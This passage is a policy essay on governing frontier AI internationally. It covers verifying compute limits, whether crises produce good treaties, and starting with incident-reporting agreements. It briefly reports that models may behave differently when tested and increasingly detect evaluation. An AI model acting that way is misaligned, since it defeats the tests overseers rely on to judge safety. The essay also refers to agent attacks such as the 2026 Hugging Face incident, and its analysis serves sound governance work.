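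The harm a rule can do also depends on how much a complying state loses if others cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly expanded its weapons programme. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it considered them of little military use, so Soviet cheating harmed it much less than secret cheating on a limit to frontier AI might.

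Whether an issue should be managed internationally or left to national regulation therefore depends partly on whether verification is possible. Even if limiting AI development strictly requires an international agreement, that agreement may not be worth signing until states can check that it is being followed.

### What other countries can check

Baker and colleagues consider rules for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm what developers declare and make sure that nobody is using large amounts of compute without declaring it. A developer could declare a training run and let inspectors repeat samples of it on computers that both sides trust. Power meters could help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Inspectors could also look for hidden data centres, interview staff and protect whistleblowers.

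| What a rule might cover | Can other countries check it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Mostly | A state may hide one or spread its chips over many sites |
| Tests of a declared model | Yes, with access to the model | The model may behave differently when tested |
| All work done in a known data centre | Partly | Nobody has yet built and tested much of the equipment |
| Small training runs | No | They resemble ordinary computing |
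| Improvements in algorithms | No | An idea can spread without any hardware |
| Use of copied weights | No | A copy can run on a few chips anywhere |

Even when a check confirms that a developer has followed a rule, the rule may not make AI safe. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that testing had become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested.

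*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic than Baker and colleagues. It concludes that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, given strong political will and some participation by the countries they monitor. Both papers describe technical gaps. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation, but expect that cheats could get around the chip-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

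Political will is also lacking. Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. Baker and colleagues propose equipment that would check a claim without revealing the underlying data. If the equipment works, it could remove part of China's objection, but both sides would first have to trust it.

Small training runs and copied weights will remain difficult to control. Future chips might encrypt a model so that only monitored chips could run it, but this would not recover copies that someone had already taken.

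### Deadlock until a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that better-designed summits will not solve these problems. The United States and China put national advantage first, and middle powers want access to AI more than strict rules. International institutions have little power to enforce rules. Rapid progress may therefore have to wait until a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

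Wilkinson and colleagues compare three earlier crises. The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter international bank rules because it hurt all the major economies, experts largely agreed on how it had spread, and existing institutions had the authority to act. The WannaCry attack of 2017 led Britain to centralise its response to cyber crises but changed little internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction. Covid-19 officially killed more than 7 million people, yet disputes over its origin and over whom to blame hindered cooperation. Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted one in May 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues consider critical parts of it missing or non-binding.

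By this comparison, many plausible AI crises would not produce good rules. If an American company's agents shut down a Chinese power grid, one great power would be harmed and the other blamed. Three cases are too few to show how often crises lead to treaties, and states have sometimes acted without a crisis. In 1959 they agreed to keep Antarctica free of military bases, and they later banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them.

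Rules made in a crisis can also be bad. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to freeze terrorists' assets. The next month, a UN committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its sanctions list. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU's measures against him because he never had a proper chance to answer the evidence.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties while they wait, as American negotiators did with hydrofluorocarbons years before other governments were ready to agree. They also want institutes that test AI to have the money and legal authority to respond to a crisis. These preparations would reduce the risk of hasty rules.

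### Does deadlock mean that national rules are better?

If states cannot agree, national regulators will have to handle the issue, perhaps badly. For example, if states fail to agree on publishing dangerous models, no country becomes better able to stop a pathogen at its border.

Whether a deadlock counts against a rule depends on why countries refuse it. If a country would reject the rule even if everyone else obeyed it, its refusal is evidence that the rule would do that country more harm than good. France, for example, might reject a bias test that required employers to record people's race. But if each country would accept the rule as long as its rivals did too, they are refusing because of the same competition that makes the rule necessary.

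American and Chinese reluctance to accept international limits on AI seems to have more than one cause. Wilkinson and colleagues say that the United States has no incentive to accept such limits on its industry because it can regulate at home if it chooses. They also say that rivals cannot trust each other to limit military capabilities, which is a reason to develop better verification.

Governments still have to plan for negotiations to fail. A country that expects no agreement on pathogens should spend more on disease surveillance and vaccines, even if an agreement would have protected it better. It should also spend less on negotiations with no prospect of success. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called the February summit in New Delhi, which Indian officials expected to draw 250,000 people, too crowded to produce a meaningful international agreement.

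The agent break-ins of 2026 are a partial test of the crisis argument. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes a "whirlwind" of lawsuits, investigations and other government action after the attack on Hugging Face. National authorities and the EU took most of this action, much as national governments handled most of the response to WannaCry. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the September summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments agreed to open an incident channel, a small joint step that followed a modest incident rather than a catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas.

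### Starting with incident reports

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), two members of the UN's former advisory body on AI, propose an international agency that a coalition of willing states could start without China or the United States. The agency would support common standards for testing and incident reporting but would not license every model.

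Reporting would be a good place to start, because companies still decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the EU AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

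An agreement could require each member to make its developers report serious incidents promptly, and to pass on reports that concern victims in other member states. Members would still decide which models to allow, so they would lose little sovereignty and could continue to experiment. They could also set stricter requirements for developers than those in the agreement. Developers can report what an agent did and whom it harmed without explaining how to repeat the attack.

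Cheating on a reporting rule would also be less dangerous than cheating on a limit on development. A country that hides an incident deprives others of a warning but does not get ahead of them in developing AI. Victims can sometimes expose the omission by reporting the attack themselves, though most victims in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed the attacks.

Countries could investigate AI incidents much as they investigate aircraft crashes. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives. For AI, the victim's country could lead the investigation, and the developer's country would have to help it obtain records. Developers would resist giving foreign officials access to their models, so participating countries might begin with written reports and interviews.

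An incident-reporting coalition without the United States would miss many of the most important incidents, because most frontier developers are there. The EU could fill part of the gap by requiring American companies that sell in Europe to report incidents, and by sharing what the law allows it to disclose. Incident reports would not slow an AI race or stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model, and governments might use a reporting agreement as an excuse to do nothing more. But the reports would give countries better evidence about which stricter rules they need.
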